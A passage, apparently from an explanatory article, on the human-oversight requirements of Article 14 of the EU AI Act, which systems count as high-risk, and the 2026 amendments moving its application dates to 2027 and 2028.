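This matches the problems with approvals, logs and undo quite closely, and Yue's agent would have failed on the last point. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must notice. Providers have to make oversight possible, and a separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Regulators could ask for evidence that these people catch errors, such as results from tests with planted mistakes, but Article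 14 doesn't specify any such test.

Most personal assistants do not count as high-risk under the Act. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it is intended for a listed sensitive use such as hiring, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. An assistant that ranked job applicants for a magazine would probably be covered, while one that sends invoices for an illustrator would not.

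Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In 2026, as part of the Digital Omnibus package, EU legislators agreed to amendments that moved this date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products.
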